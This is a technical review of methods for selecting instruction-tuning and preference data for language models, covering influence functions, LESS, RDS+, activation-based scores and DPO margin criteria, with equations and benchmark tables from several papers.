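Let ℓ(z; θ) be the loss on example z of a model with parameters θ. Training on N examples looks for the parameters θ* that minimise the average loss J(θ). At that minimum the gradient ∇J, the list of the loss's slopes with respect to each parameter, is zero. Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, start the derivation by giving one example a little extra weight, ε/N. The new minimum θ(ε) must satisfy

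$$\nabla J(\theta(\varepsilon)) + \frac{\varepsilon}{N}\nabla \ell(z;\theta(\varepsilon)) = 0.$$

Differentiating with respect to ε at ε = 0 shows how fast the minimum moves:

$$H\,\frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon} + \frac{1}{N}\nabla \ell(z;\theta^*) = 0, \quad\text{so}\quad \frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon} = -\frac{1}{N}H^{-1}\nabla \ell(z;\theta^*).$$

Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of J, which describes how the slopes change as the parameters move. Removing z means setting ε to −1, which shifts the parameters by about (1/N) H⁻¹∇ℓ(z; θ*). Multiplying this shift by the gradient of the validation loss gives the change in that loss:

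$$L_{\mathrm{val}}(\theta_{-z}) - L_{\mathrm{val}}(\theta^*) \approx \frac{1}{N}\,\nabla L_{\mathrm{val}}(\theta^*)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell(z;\theta^*).$$

If the result is positive, removing the example would raise the validation loss, so the example helps. The factor 1/N is the same for every example, so it does not affect the ranking. The rest of the right-hand side is the example's influence.

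For a model with a billion parameters, H has 10¹⁸ entries, far too many to store or invert. The usual shortcut replaces H with the identity matrix, which leaves a dot product:

$$I(z) \approx \nabla L_{\mathrm{val}}(\theta)^{\top}\,\nabla \ell(z;\theta).$$

L_val is an average over the validation examples, so its gradient is the average of their gradients. A training example scores highly if its gradient points in the same direction as that average.

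*LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) derives the dot product without a Hessian. A step of plain gradient descent on z with learning rate η moves the parameters by −η∇ℓ(z; θ), and so lowers the validation loss by about η times the dot product. This estimates the effect of taking one training step on z now, whereas leave-one-out retraining measures how the finished model would differ if z had never been in the data.

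### What the Hessian contributes

Koh and Liang describe the inverse Hessian as measuring the "resistance" of the other training examples. Suppose that a model has only two parameters, the validation gradient is (1, 1), and the Hessian has 4 and 0.25 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere:

| Example | Gradient | Dot product | Influence with the Hessian |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | 2 | 0.5 |
| B | (0, 1) | 1 | 4 |

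The dot product ranks A first, but the full formula ranks B first. The loss on the other examples rises steeply as the first parameter changes, so removing A would barely move that parameter. The other examples constrain the second parameter only weakly, so removing B would shift it much further.

The same thing happened when Koh and Liang trained a classifier to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. Without the Hessian, every training image with the same label as the test image appeared helpful and every other image appeared harmful. Including the Hessian showed that many images with the same label were harmful. For a simple classifier of all ten digits, the predicted effect of removing a training image closely matched the effect of retraining without it.

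Hong and colleagues found that more faithful approximations of the Hessian consistently gave better influence scores in small networks trained on 1,617 images of digits. The evidence from language models is less clear. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025), which used one small dataset to train a reward model, found that gradient similarity, which replaces the Hessian with the identity, was better at identifying helpful examples but possibly worse at identifying harmful ones. If so, gradient similarity is safer for choosing helpful examples than for removing harmful ones.

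Even the full formula rests on assumptions that language models violate. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, point out that it requires a true minimum of the loss, which training rarely reaches, and that the result of leave-one-out retraining varies with the randomness of training. They tested influence scores on GPT-2-type models. They first removed every sentence with a certain grammatical construction or fact from the training text to confirm that the model had learned the property from those sentences, then checked whether those sentences received high influence scores. The high-scoring examples were relevant on average but did not always contain the property.

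### LESS: influence for instruction data

LESS uses the training-step version of influence to select instruction data for a particular task. The developer supplies a few examples of the task, and LESS picks the 5% of the pool whose gradients best match those of the supplied examples.

These gradients should come from the model as it will be during training, but that depends on which data LESS selects. Xia and colleagues therefore first train the model on a random 5% of the pool for four epochs, or passes through the data, and save a checkpoint after each. An example's score is a sum over the four checkpoints, weighted by learning rate. This warm-up accounted for nearly all of the gain over random data. Llama-2-7B averaged 49.3 on three benchmarks when the gradients came from warmed-up checkpoints, 46.2 when they came from the base model, and 46.0 when the data was chosen at random.

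Storing a 7-billion-number gradient for each of 270,000 examples would be impractical. The warm-up therefore trains only low-rank adapters (LoRA), small matrices added to the frozen model, which have 135 million parameters. LESS then shrinks each gradient to 8,192 numbers, each a sum of the gradient's entries with random signs. With enough such sums, the dot products between gradients stay roughly proportional to their original values. The stored gradients take 17.7 gigabytes.

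Another adjustment accounts for Adam, the usual optimiser for training language models. Adam divides a running average of recent gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares. This evens out the step sizes across parameters, but it also means that Adam does not step straight down the gradient. LESS therefore replaces the training example's gradient with the step Adam would take, and leaves the validation gradient unchanged. In a test with a warm-up on the whole pool, this raised the average score from 49.7 to 50.5.

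LESS also uses the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so it compares only their directions. An instruction example's gradient is an average over its tokens and tends to be smaller for long responses, so the plain dot product favours short responses, whereas many other criteria favour long ones. On BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks, the examples selected by dot product were about a fifth as long as those selected by cosine. The model trained on them scored 37.4, compared with 38.9 for randomly selected data and 41.5 for the cosine selection.

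Computing the gradients for LESS took 48 hours on one A100 GPU, but they can be reused for many tasks, and each new selection takes less than a minute. LESS also matches examples on more than vocabulary. Given a Bengali question-answering example, it picked a question-answering example in English, while methods based on word frequencies and hidden representations picked Bengali texts for other tasks, such as classifying hate speech.

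Across three models and three benchmarks, LESS beat random selection in all nine cases and training on the full pool in five. On MMLU, however, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 and Mistral-7B both did better without fine-tuning, so the pool may have contained little data that would help them on that test. *PRISM* (2026), which adds preference weights to the influence signal, uses LESS as a baseline at the same 5% budget.

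### Comparing activations

Activations are the numbers a network's neurons produce while it processes a text. Computing them takes a forward pass and no gradients, so finding data for a target task by comparing activations takes less compute than comparing gradients. In *Neuron-Aware Data Selection in Instruction Tuning for Large Language Models*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) record how each layer's activations change between the first and last tokens of examples of the target skill. They find the direction in which these changes vary most in each layer and score each candidate by how far its activations extend in that direction, summed over the layers. Llama-2-7B trained on the top 10% of the GPT-4 version of Alpaca averaged 37.2 on nine tests, compared with 36.0 for the full pool and 35.7 for a random 10%. The paper reports the gain over the full pool as 3.24%, which is a relative increase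 equal to 1.2 points.

One neuron can respond to unrelated things, such as academic citations and web requests, which makes unrelated texts look similar. Ma, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Specific Data Selection for Instruction Tuning via Monosemantic Neuronal Activations*, therefore use a sparse autoencoder. This is a network that converts the activations into a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once (here 192 per token), and each of which tends to represent a single concept. They average the features over a text's tokens, average again over the target examples to get a prototype, and compare a text a with the prototype b by

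$$\frac{\sum_k \min(a_k, b_k)}{\sum_k \max(a_k, b_k)}.$$

For the lists (3, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 1), the similarity is 2/4, or 0.5.

Llama-3.1-8B averaged 55.8 on five benchmarks after fine-tuning on the 5% of OpenHermes-2.5, a pool of a million examples, that the activation method selected. It averaged 54.7 with data selected by LESS, 54.2 with the full pool and 52.7 with random data. On the pool that Xia and colleagues had used, the activation method matched the full data at 67.2. LESS scored 65.1, below both random selection (66.1) and the model without fine-tuning (66.6), so its advantage on the older Llama models did not carry over to this one.

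Activations represent a text's content, and perhaps the kind of reasoning it calls for, but not what the model would learn from it. A wrong solution to an equation probably activates many of the same features as a correct one, but its gradient would push the model towards different tokens.

### The influence of a preference pair

To get the influence of a preference pair, one puts the gradient of the DPO loss into the dot product. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, do this. Write m for the pair's implicit margin, and g_w and g_l for the gradients of the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected outputs. With n validation pairs, the influence is

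$$I(d) = \beta^2\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,\Big\langle \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma(-\beta m_i)\,(g_w^{(i)} - g_l^{(i)}),\; g_w - g_l \Big\rangle,$$

where the angle brackets are a dot product. The vector g_w − g_l is the direction in which training moves the parameters to favour the preferred output over the rejected one. Influence is positive if this agrees with the validation pairs' weighted average direction, and negative if it opposes it. Swapping the labels reverses the vector, so mislabelled pairs will tend to have negative influence. The factor σ(−βm) is the DPO gradient weight, which brings the influence close to zero for pairs that the model already orders correctly by a wide margin.

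Zhang and colleagues tested whether the pairs with the highest influence make the best training data, using 5,000 training pairs, 3,000 validation pairs and 300 test pairs from UltraFeedback. They trained Qwen3-0.6B-Base and Llama-3.2-1B with DPO for five epochs and ranked the training pairs by influence at each epoch's checkpoint. They then continued training from each checkpoint on only the lowest, middle or highest third of the pairs.

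Training on the lowest third raised the test loss and pushed the average test margin below zero, so these pairs taught the models to prefer the rejected outputs. With the middle third, the loss fell steadily and the margin rose. With the highest third, the test loss fell at first and then rose, even though the average margin kept growing.

Average loss and average margin can rise together because the DPO loss flattens out at large margins. For example, two test pairs with scaled margins of 1 each have a loss of 0.313. If one margin grows to 5 and the other falls to −1, the average margin doubles to 2. The losses become 0.007 and 1.313, so the average loss roughly doubles, to 0.660. Zhang and colleagues conclude that training on the highest third overfits, widening the margins of a few pairs at the expense of many others.

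They blame the validation set, whose labels reflect the annotators' subjective judgements, so its average gradient is only a rough guide to what people prefer. They show formally that noise in the validation labels lowers the correlation between measured and true influence. But a lower correlation makes both the middle and the top of the ranking less reliable, so the experiment is the main evidence for choosing the middle third. Another possible reason is that influence describes the effect of one small step, and pairs that all push the model in the same direction may help less together than their separate scores suggest. Length may matter too. DPO sums log-probabilities over tokens without averaging, so long outputs can have large gradients and may be overrepresented at both ends of the ranking.

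The truncated influence function applies this finding by keeping only pairs whose influence lies between a lower and an upper percentile. Outliers are also a problem with reasoning data. *Influence Functions for Efficient Data Selection in Reasoning* (2025) applies thresholds to both scores and ranks, so that a few validation questions with very large scores do not determine the selection.

### Two cheaper scores

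Truncated influence still needs a gradient for every training and validation pair. Zhang and colleagues replace it with two scores that need only forward passes. The first, LossDiff, uses a copy of the current model that they train further on the validation pairs:

$$\mathrm{LossDiff}(d) = \ell(d;\theta) - \ell(d;\theta_{\mathrm{val}}).$$

If the copy had taken a single gradient step, its parameters would be θ_val = θ − η∇L_val(θ), and LossDiff would be, to first order, η∇L_val(θ)ᵀ∇ℓ(d; θ), which is η times the influence. The copy trains for many steps, so the match is only approximate. The rank correlation between LossDiff and influence was 0.80 on the Qwen model.

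The second score is the implicit margin multiplied by β. It has no such derivation and uses no validation data, but its rank correlation with influence reached 0.66 on the Llama model. The relationship weakened during training, and by the fifth epoch the ordinary (Pearson) correlation was only 0.06. This is probably because, under the formula, a pair's margin grows as the model learns it, while its influence shrinks towards zero.

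The combined method, LossDiff-IRM (IRM stands for implicit reward margin), keeps the pairs that fall in the middle band of both scores. The two scores have different sources of error, so a bad pair that falls in one band may fall outside the other. If each band excludes the lowest and highest tenth of the pairs, it keeps 80% of them. If the scores were unrelated, 64% of the pairs would fall in both bands, which is the budget in most of the main experiments. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) instead keeps the pairs with the smallest implicit margins.

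Computing exact influence for the 5,000 pairs with Llama-3.2-1B took about 10 hours on one H100 GPU. Computing the two proxies took 5 minutes, excluding the time to train the model and its copy. The influence calculation could be faster, since LESS processed 270,000 examples in 48 hours with a model seven times the size. If a gradient takes about three times the compute of a forward pass, as Yin and Rush estimate, most of the 120-fold difference in time must come from how the gradients were calculated.

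Zhang and colleagues checked the proxies by measuring how much their selections overlapped with those of exact truncated influence. They divided the number of pairs that both methods selected by the size of the smaller selection. After one epoch on the Llama model, the overlap was 0.67 for LossDiff, 0.70 for the margin and 0.77 for the two combined. These figures are less impressive when compared with chance. If exact influence kept 60% of the pool, for example, a random subset of the same size or smaller would have an average overlap of 0.60. Training results are better evidence for the proxies. Pythia-410M had a win rate on AlpacaEval of 86.2% when trained on pairs chosen by exact influence, 85.2% on pairs chosen by the proxies and 73.5% on the full data.

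### Results with about half to two-thirds of the data

For the main experiments, Zhang and colleagues split UltraFeedback into 48,908 training pairs and 12,227 validation pairs. They trained five models and measured win rates against each model's own version before preference training. The AlpacaEval results with DPO were:

| Target model | Budget | Full data | Random | Reward model | LossDiff-IRM |
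|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64% | 78.4 | 75.9 | 83.8 | 87.1 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 64% | 63.9 | 64.1 | 69.4 | 71.5 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 64% | 67.1 | 64.0 | 70.9 | 76.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 52% | 66.2 | 68.2 | 70.8 | 76.4 |
| Pythia-410M | 56% | 73.5 | 76.6 | 80.6 | 85.2 |

The "Reward model" column gives results for the pairs with the largest external margins. LossDiff-IRM beat training on the full data and random selection on every model. It also did well with SLiC, a preference loss that stops pushing a pair apart once its margin is large enough. The paper reports its main gains as relative increases. On Llama-3.1-8B with DPO, the reported 11.42% gain is a rise in average win rate across four benchmarks from 77.8% to 86.6%, or about 8.8 points.

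Some of the lead could come from longer answers. Zhang and colleagues call their win rates length-controlled, but they only instruct the judge to ignore length and count each tie as half a win, without the regression that corrects AlpacaEval scores for length. The advantage over other recent methods is also less consistent than it appears in the table. With Qwen3-8B-Base, RS-DPO, which generates new pairs from the model's own answers, scored 74.1 on AlpacaEval, compared with 71.5 for LossDiff-IRM.

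LossDiff seems to account for most of the improvement. On Llama-3.1-8B, selecting 80% of the pairs with LossDiff alone gave an AlpacaEval win rate of 84.4%. Using the margin alone to select 80% gave 77.3%, slightly below the result of training on all the pairs. The method produces a better model but does not save training compute. With one epoch each for the warm-up and the copy, and two for the final model, it processes about 124,000 pairs at a 64% budget, compared with 98,000 for two epochs on all the pairs.

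Training on only the pairs that LossDiff-IRM had dropped reduced win rates by an average of 12.59% relative to training on the full data, or about 8.8 points. The lowest win rate was 46.9%, for Qwen3-8B-Base trained with DPO and tested on Vicuna-Bench, so preference training had made that model slightly worse. That benchmark has only 80 prompts, though, and the models trained on dropped pairs won more than half the time in the other eleven comparisons. The dropped sets were also smaller than the selected ones, which may account for some of the difference. Most of the dropped pairs seem to be less useful than the selected ones, but not harmful.

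Zhang and colleagues also flipped 10 to 40% of the validation labels before selecting pairs. With 40% flipped, Llama-3.1-8B's win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 87.1 to 80.4%, still above the 78.4% from training on the full data. They attribute this to pairs of medium influence being less sensitive to noise. Another, simpler reason is that a symmetrical middle band would contain the same pairs even if every score changed sign, while the highest and lowest pairs would trade places. The method therefore depends less on correct validation labels than a rule that keeps the highest-scoring pairs does.

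### Does a pair's value depend on the model?

Influence depends on the model's current parameters, so the same pair can have a positive score for one model and a negative score for another. Zhang and colleagues argue that the quality of preference data depends on the model as well as the data. They found that the pairs selected for different Pythia models overlapped more than those selected for models from different families. Filtering by GPT-4's scores raised Llama-3.1-8B's AlpacaEval win rate from 78.4% to 81.1% but left Qwen3-8B-Base's at 63.8%, about the same as with the full data. LossDiff-IRM beat such fixed filters, but this is weaker evidence because it also uses 12,000 validation pairs and a different selection rule.

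A more direct test is to train one model on data selected for another. Xia and colleagues did this with instruction data, and it worked well. Mistral-7B averaged 59.4 on three benchmarks whether it was trained on its own selections or those of Llama-2-7B. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 did slightly better with the smaller Llama's selections (54.0) than with its own (53.1). Ma and colleagues had a similar result when they chose data for OLMo-7B using the activations of a Llama 3 model. OLMo averaged 32.4, compared with 30.6 for LESS and 26.3 for random selection.

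However, selections made by the much weaker Pythia models did not help Llama-2-7B. On TydiQA, a multilingual question-answering test, Llama-2-7B scored between 48.7 and 53.0 when trained on their selections and 52.7 when trained on random data, though Xia and colleagues ran this test only once. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) found a similar limit: small and large models usually responded to changes in their training data in strongly correlated ways, but the correlation could break down when the small model was very small. For instruction data, then, the selector model can differ from the target model if their abilities are not too far apart. It is less certain whether preference pairs transfer as well, because the evidence comes from comparing selections and filters, not from exchanging the selected pairs between models.

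## Does selecting instruction data beat choosing at random?

Most of the experiments described so far selected a few thousand examples from pools of at most a few hundred thousand. Developers of released chat models often train on hundreds of thousands of examples taken from millions. Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested selection at this larger scale in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*. Most of the methods they tried did worse than random selection, but one that compares the pool with examples of the target tasks did better.

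Ivison and colleagues' main pool has 5.8 million examples, taken from the full datasets behind the training mixture for Tülu 2, a family of open models. About 70% of it comes from one dataset, Open Orca. A second pool, from the sources of Tülu 3, has 4.8 million examples. They selected between 10,000 and 2.5 million examples and mostly trained Llama 2 7B on them for two epochs. Their seven tests were MMLU, BBH, TydiQA, AlpacaEval, GSM8k (school mathematics), Codex (programming) and SQuAD (questions about a given passage).

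They used two kinds of random selection. Unbalanced selection gives every example the same chance, so most of the subset comes from Open Orca. Balanced selection takes equal numbers from each source until the smaller sources run out. The other methods were LESS, IFD, two versions of perplexity, similarity under two embedding models, and RDS+, their own version of representation-based data similarity.

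### How RDS+ chooses examples

RDS+ needs a query set, a small sample of examples of the target task with their answers. GSM8k's query set has eight worked problems and SQuAD's has 500 questions. A language model, by default the one to be trained, processes every query and every example in the pool. For each token i, its last layer produces a list of numbers called a hidden state, h_i. RDS+ averages these over the L tokens of the text, with weights that rise with position:

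$$e = \sum_{i=1}^{L} w_i h_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{i}{1 + 2 + \dots + L}.$$

In a text of three tokens, the weights are 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. Later tokens get more weight because the model processes text from left to right, so their hidden states reflect more of the text. The similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their weighted average hidden states.

The method then goes through the query examples in turn, takes the most similar remaining example for each, and repeats until it reaches the budget. With eight queries and a budget of 10,000, it selects 1,250 examples for each query. Taking the examples with the highest similarity overall could fill the subset with matches for one or two queries.

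To select for several tasks at once, RDS+ scores each example for each task by its highest similarity to any of that task's queries, then picks the highest-scoring examples for each task in turn. Averaging the scores across tasks instead lowered the trained model's average result from 50.9 to 47.9. Similarity scores were higher for GSM8k than for AlpacaEval, so mathematics examples probably displaced other material.

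### Results as the pool grows

The table shows average scores over the seven tests. Ivison and colleagues trained a separate model for each task at the 10,000-example budgets and one model for all seven tasks at the 326,000-example budget.

| Method | 10,000 of 200,000 | 10,000 of 5.8 million | 326,000 of 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, unbalanced | 40.9 | 40.7 | 44.5 |
| Random, balanced | 42.2 | 41.1 | 47.5 |
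| Highest perplexity | 34.2 | 30.4 | 36.6 |
| Middle perplexity | 39.4 | 38.9 | 41.3 |
| IFD | 38.7 | 35.8 | 35.7 |
| LESS | 44.2 | – | – |
| Embeddings (NV-Embed) | 42.7 | 41.6 | 45.3 |
| Embeddings (GTR) | 42.1 | 46.4 | 48.0 |
| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 | 50.9 |

Selecting the examples with the highest perplexity trailed balanced random selection by 8.0 points with the small pool and 10.7 with the large one. For IFD, the gap grew from 3.5 points to 5.3. NV-Embed fell behind balanced random selection only when one model was used for all the tasks. LESS has no results for the large pool because its gradients would have taken too much compute.

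IFD's average obscures a large difference between benchmarks. With 326,000 examples, the model trained on its selection scored 57.4 on AlpacaEval, compared with 43.2 for balanced random data, but 17.0 on SQuAD, compared with 87.9. IFD had favoured ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and such data helps on AlpacaEval.

RDS+ did best in all three settings. With 326,000 examples, about 6% of the pool, it matched training on the full pool and beat Tülu 2's mixture of the same size, which scored 49.5. However, more than half of its 3.4-point lead over balanced random selection came from GSM8k, where it scored 35.2 against 21.8. Balanced random selection did slightly better on MMLU and BBH. On the Tülu 3 pool, with 939,000 examples and Llama 3.1 8B, RDS+ led by only 1.4 points (76.1 against 74.7).

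### Known tasks and general ability

The query sets give RDS+ information that random selection lacks. They contain no test questions, but they come from the same benchmarks, and the eight GSM8k problems also appear in the test prompts. This advantage is fair if a developer knows what the model is for, but it makes the results weaker evidence of whether a method can find data that is good in general.

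Ivison and colleagues tested this by taking their queries from Arena Hard, a set of difficult user requests. On the Tülu 2 pool, the model averaged 50.4, nearly as high as with queries from the benchmarks. On the Tülu 3 pool, it averaged 67.3, more than 7 points below random selection. Its AlpacaEval score of 84.5 was the highest of all, but it scored 49.4 on TydiQA, where balanced random data gave 68.8. Selecting data with queries that represent only one kind of request can evidently make a model much worse at other tasks.

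Two earlier papers, both from 2024, tested selection for general ability on models that are now old. *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* selected 10,000 examples from OpenHermes-2.5, which has a million, and from 440,000 English conversations in WildChat. None of its six methods was significantly better than random selection. However, the significance test seems to have pooled scores from very different benchmarks, so only a very large improvement would have been significant. The paper also ran LESS with 1,000 random examples from each pool as the validation set. This made LESS look for data that resembles the pool, which a random sample already does, so the result is not evidence against LESS for a known task.

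Selecting by length worked better than the six methods with one of the two models. The researchers divided the pool into clusters and chose examples within each by length. Llama 3 8B averaged 56.2 on OpenHermes, above all five random draws (51.6 to 54.0) but below the full pool (57.2). Qwen2-7B scored 58.2 with the same rule, about the same as the random average.

Diddee and Ippolito found that even the ranking of methods was unstable. On Dolly, a set of 15,000 human-written examples, IFD did best on AlpacaEval when 5,000 examples were selected and worst when 10,000 were. Only DEITA consistently beat random selection on that benchmark. They suggest focusing on selection for a stated objective, since the best method varies across benchmarks of general instruction-following.

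### When scoring costs more than it saves

Suppose a developer wants to select 10,000 training examples from a pool of 200,000, using the same model for scoring and training. If a forward pass on one example takes one unit of compute, training on an example takes about three units per epoch, or six for two epochs. RDS+ needs one unit for each example in the pool. LESS needs nine units per example, not counting its warm-up, if it computes gradients at three checkpoints, as Ivison and colleagues assume.

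| Training data | Scoring | Training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full pool | 0 | 1,200,000 | 1,200,000 |
| Random 10,000 | 0 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| RDS+ 10,000 | 200,000 | 60,000 | 260,000 |
| LESS 10,000 | 1,800,000 | 60,000 | 1,860,000 |

Selecting with LESS saves 1.14 million units of training compute but uses 1.8 million for scoring, so the total is 55% more than training on everything. Selecting fewer examples would not bring the total below full training, because scoring alone uses more compute than that. If scoring takes s units per example and training takes 6, selection uses less compute than training on the full pool only when the share kept is below 1 − s/6. For RDS+, this limit is five-sixths.

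Beating random selection is harder because selection also takes compute. Selecting 10,000 examples with RDS+ and training on them takes 260,000 units of compute, enough to train on 43,000 random examples. The selected examples must therefore train a better model than those 43,000, not just a better one than 10,000 random examples. This disadvantage shrinks as more examples are selected, and at 100,000, RDS+ takes as much compute as training on 133,000 random ones.

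This fits Ivison and colleagues' finding that, for a given amount of compute, RDS+ overtook random selection only at around 326,000 examples. Their formula counts two scoring passes per example, so with one pass RDS+ might overtake random selection with fewer examples. A smaller selector would reduce the compute further. Eight target models averaged 61.9 when a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model selected their data, compared with 63.0 for the best selector, Llama 2 7B.

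Yin and Rush had already argued in 2024 that comparisons should include the compute used to score data, after training more than 600 models on data selected for particular tasks. LESS was the best method when they counted only training compute. When they included scoring, matching words or using a small embedding model was better for target models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. These models were too close in size to the 7-billion-parameter selector for perplexity or LESS to justify their extra compute. Even when LESS reused its gradients across tasks, it took 10 tasks to match the most efficient alternatives and 20 to beat them.

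Diddee and Ippolito also found that selecting data can take longer than training on all of it. On their hardware, training on all of Alpaca took 120 minutes, while selecting from it took 260 minutes with DEITA and 855 with IFD. On the larger Evol set, full training took 1,620 minutes, while selection took 1,000 with DEITA and 3,290 with IFD.

### Why small-pool results may not carry over

Some small pools contain many bad examples, and removing them is an easy way to improve a model. *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* (2026) scores instructions by how much a model's answers to them diverge. With 10,000 examples, it reports higher average scores than random selection and seven other methods on three pools. Its gains were largest on noisy data. On a pool of step-by-step reasoning examples, it beat training a Llama 3 model on the full pool by 4.89 points.

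With a fixed budget, selection also becomes stricter as the pool grows. The top 10,000 examples are 5% of a pool of 200,000 but 0.17% of a pool of 5.8 million. Examples with such extreme scores on any measure are likely to be peculiar, or to come mostly from one source. This may be why selecting by perplexity or IFD worked less well when there was more data to choose from.

Comparing a selected subset with the full pool also means comparing very different amounts of training. At Ivison and colleagues' batch size of 128, two epochs take about 156 steps on 10,000 examples and 91,000 steps on the full pool, so training settings that suit one run may not suit the other. Using a random subset of the same size as the baseline removes most of this difference, although a selection method that favours long responses still results in training on more tokens.

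Researchers can also tune a method on the tests they use to evaluate it. Ivison and colleagues chose the weighting in RDS+ by comparing variants on the same seven benchmarks. This probably inflates its scores slightly, but not by enough to explain its lead. A version using only the final token's hidden state averaged 45.4 with the small pool, still above LESS and random selection.

Comparing a method with a single random draw can be just as misleading. *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* tested DiverseEvol, which repeatedly adds examples unlike those already chosen, with Llama 3 8B on OpenHermes. DiverseEvol averaged 53.5, which was 1.8 points above the worst random draw and 0.6 below the best, so a paper with one draw could have reported a gain or a loss. Ivison and colleagues averaged three random runs but ran each of the other methods once, so the 1.4-point lead on the Tülu 3 pool is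 uncertain.

### Tests from 2026

In *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison for known tasks, with three runs per method. They selected 500 to 10,000 examples from Ivison and colleagues' subsampled Tülu 2 data, which has about 198,000. Targeted selection usually beat random selection when few examples were selected, but its advantage shrank as the number grew. One reason is that once a method has used the closest matches in the pool, it has to take less and less relevant examples.

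With Llama 2 7B, LESS did best on BBH, TydiQA and MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), and RDS+ did best on GSM8k. But in the earlier ranking, RDS+ led LESS by 2.2 points on average, with most of that lead coming from a single run on Codex, which has only 148 test problems. When Nayak and colleagues switched to Dolci Instruct, a newer pool, RDS+ often matched or beat LESS on BBH, Codex and GSM8k. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen3 4B did better without fine-tuning, so no selection from the pool would have been worth training on.

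They also found that LESS needs much less compute when a small model selects the data. Data selected for Llama 2 7B using gradients from SmolLM models with 135 million parameters matched or beat random data on all five tasks. In the example above, a selector of that size would cut the compute for scoring from 1.8 million units to about 35,000. Not every small model works, since Pythia-160M was no better than random on several tasks.

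For general ability, the most promising results come from covering the pool evenly. *Rethinking Data Selection* divides the pool into as many clusters as there are examples to keep and draws one example at random from each. On three single-topic question sets, this was about as good as random selection, which already covers such data well. On 50,000 examples from the more varied Tülu 3 mixture, it beat random selection at four of five budgets, by 0.5 to 2 points averaged over MMLU, BBH and the programming test HumanEval, and scored 1.1 points lower at the other. Its best HumanEval score was 40.2, with a quarter of the data, compared with 45.9 for training on all 50,000 examples. Choosing the hardest example in each cluster instead of a random one did not improve results.

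*From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) searches for a good recipe to build the subset instead of relying on one score. With three models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, its subsets beat the full pool by 1.8 to 3.7 points on reasoning tests similar to the training data, and beat the better of two random baselines by 0.9 to 4.1 points. On held-out graph problems, the 1-billion-parameter model did better when trained on the full pool.

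## Should preference pairs with large or small margins be kept?

The margin of a preference pair is how much higher the scoring model rates the preferred output than the other, so a negative margin means that it rates the preferred output lower. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026), a survey of how developers build preference data, distinguishes two approaches to choosing pairs. Margin-based methods select pairs whose better and worse outputs are clearly distinct, while uncertainty-based methods select pairs on which the model has low confidence. The pairs that one approach ranks highest are often those the other ranks lowest, yet researchers report gains over random selection from both.

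### Two margins that barely correlate

Deng and colleagues calculated the external and implicit margins of every pair in UltraFeedback. They used Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B for the external margins and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, trained with DPO on 2,000 random pairs, for the implicit ones. Skywork was then the best reward model of its size on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model scores the better of two answers higher. The two margins correlated only weakly. Pairs with large positive implicit margins had external margins ranging from strongly positive to strongly negative, and vice versa. They showed this in a scatter plot without a correlation coefficient, but the pattern recurred on their other datasets.

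Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) similarly found, in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, that external margins overlapped heavily across three levels of difficulty. They had sorted the pairs into these levels by a loss that depends only on the implicit margin. The overlap was heavy whether a reward model or GPT-4 supplied the scores.

In theory, the two margins should agree. For a model that has fully learned a reward r, the DPO derivation gives

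$$r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) = \beta\,(\Delta_w - \Delta_l),$$

so the external margin equals the implicit margin times β on every pair. A mismatch can mean that the selector model has not finished learning, which is likely after only 2,000 pairs. It can also mean that the labels it learned from reflect different preferences from the reward model's. Even two reward models can disagree. Deng and colleagues took pairs of sampled answers with the widest margin under one reward model and scored them with another that does about as well on RewardBench. Many of those pairs then had ambiguous margins.

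### Choosing pairs before labelling

Before a pair is labelled, a method can use only the size of its margin, not the sign. According to Song, active preference learning aims to select the pairs whose labels should be most informative. The version that Oh and colleagues tested favours pairs with large absolute implicit margins. If the annotator agrees with the model on such a pair, the label confirms what the model already does, but if they disagree, the label either corrects a confident mistake or is itself wrong. The value of these labels therefore depends on how often the model is confidently wrong.

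Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis*, use external scores instead, recording their mean and variance across each prompt's answers. For two answers with scores a and b, the variance is (a − b)²/4, so ranking prompts by variance is the same as ranking them by absolute external margin. They set aside the third of the pool with the highest variance and split the rest by mean score. They hypothesize that the best training data has a high mean and low variance, meaning that the answers are good but hard to tell apart.

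They tested this on UltraFeedback with two target models and two training methods, DPO and SimPO. SimPO is a variant of DPO that uses the average log-probability per token and needs no reference model. Each answer's score was its similarity in meaning to an answer written by GPT-4o. The AlpacaEval win rates were:

| Target and method | Random third | High variance | Low variance, low mean | Low variance, high mean | Full data |
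|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, DPO | 13.5 | 8.6 | 11.6 | 17.7 | 18.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, SimPO | 4.9 | 4.2 | 5.2 | 25.2 | 17.5 |
| Mistral-7B, DPO | 6.8 | 6.9 | 7.2 | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| Mistral-7B, SimPO | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5.2 | 5.8 | 5.3 |

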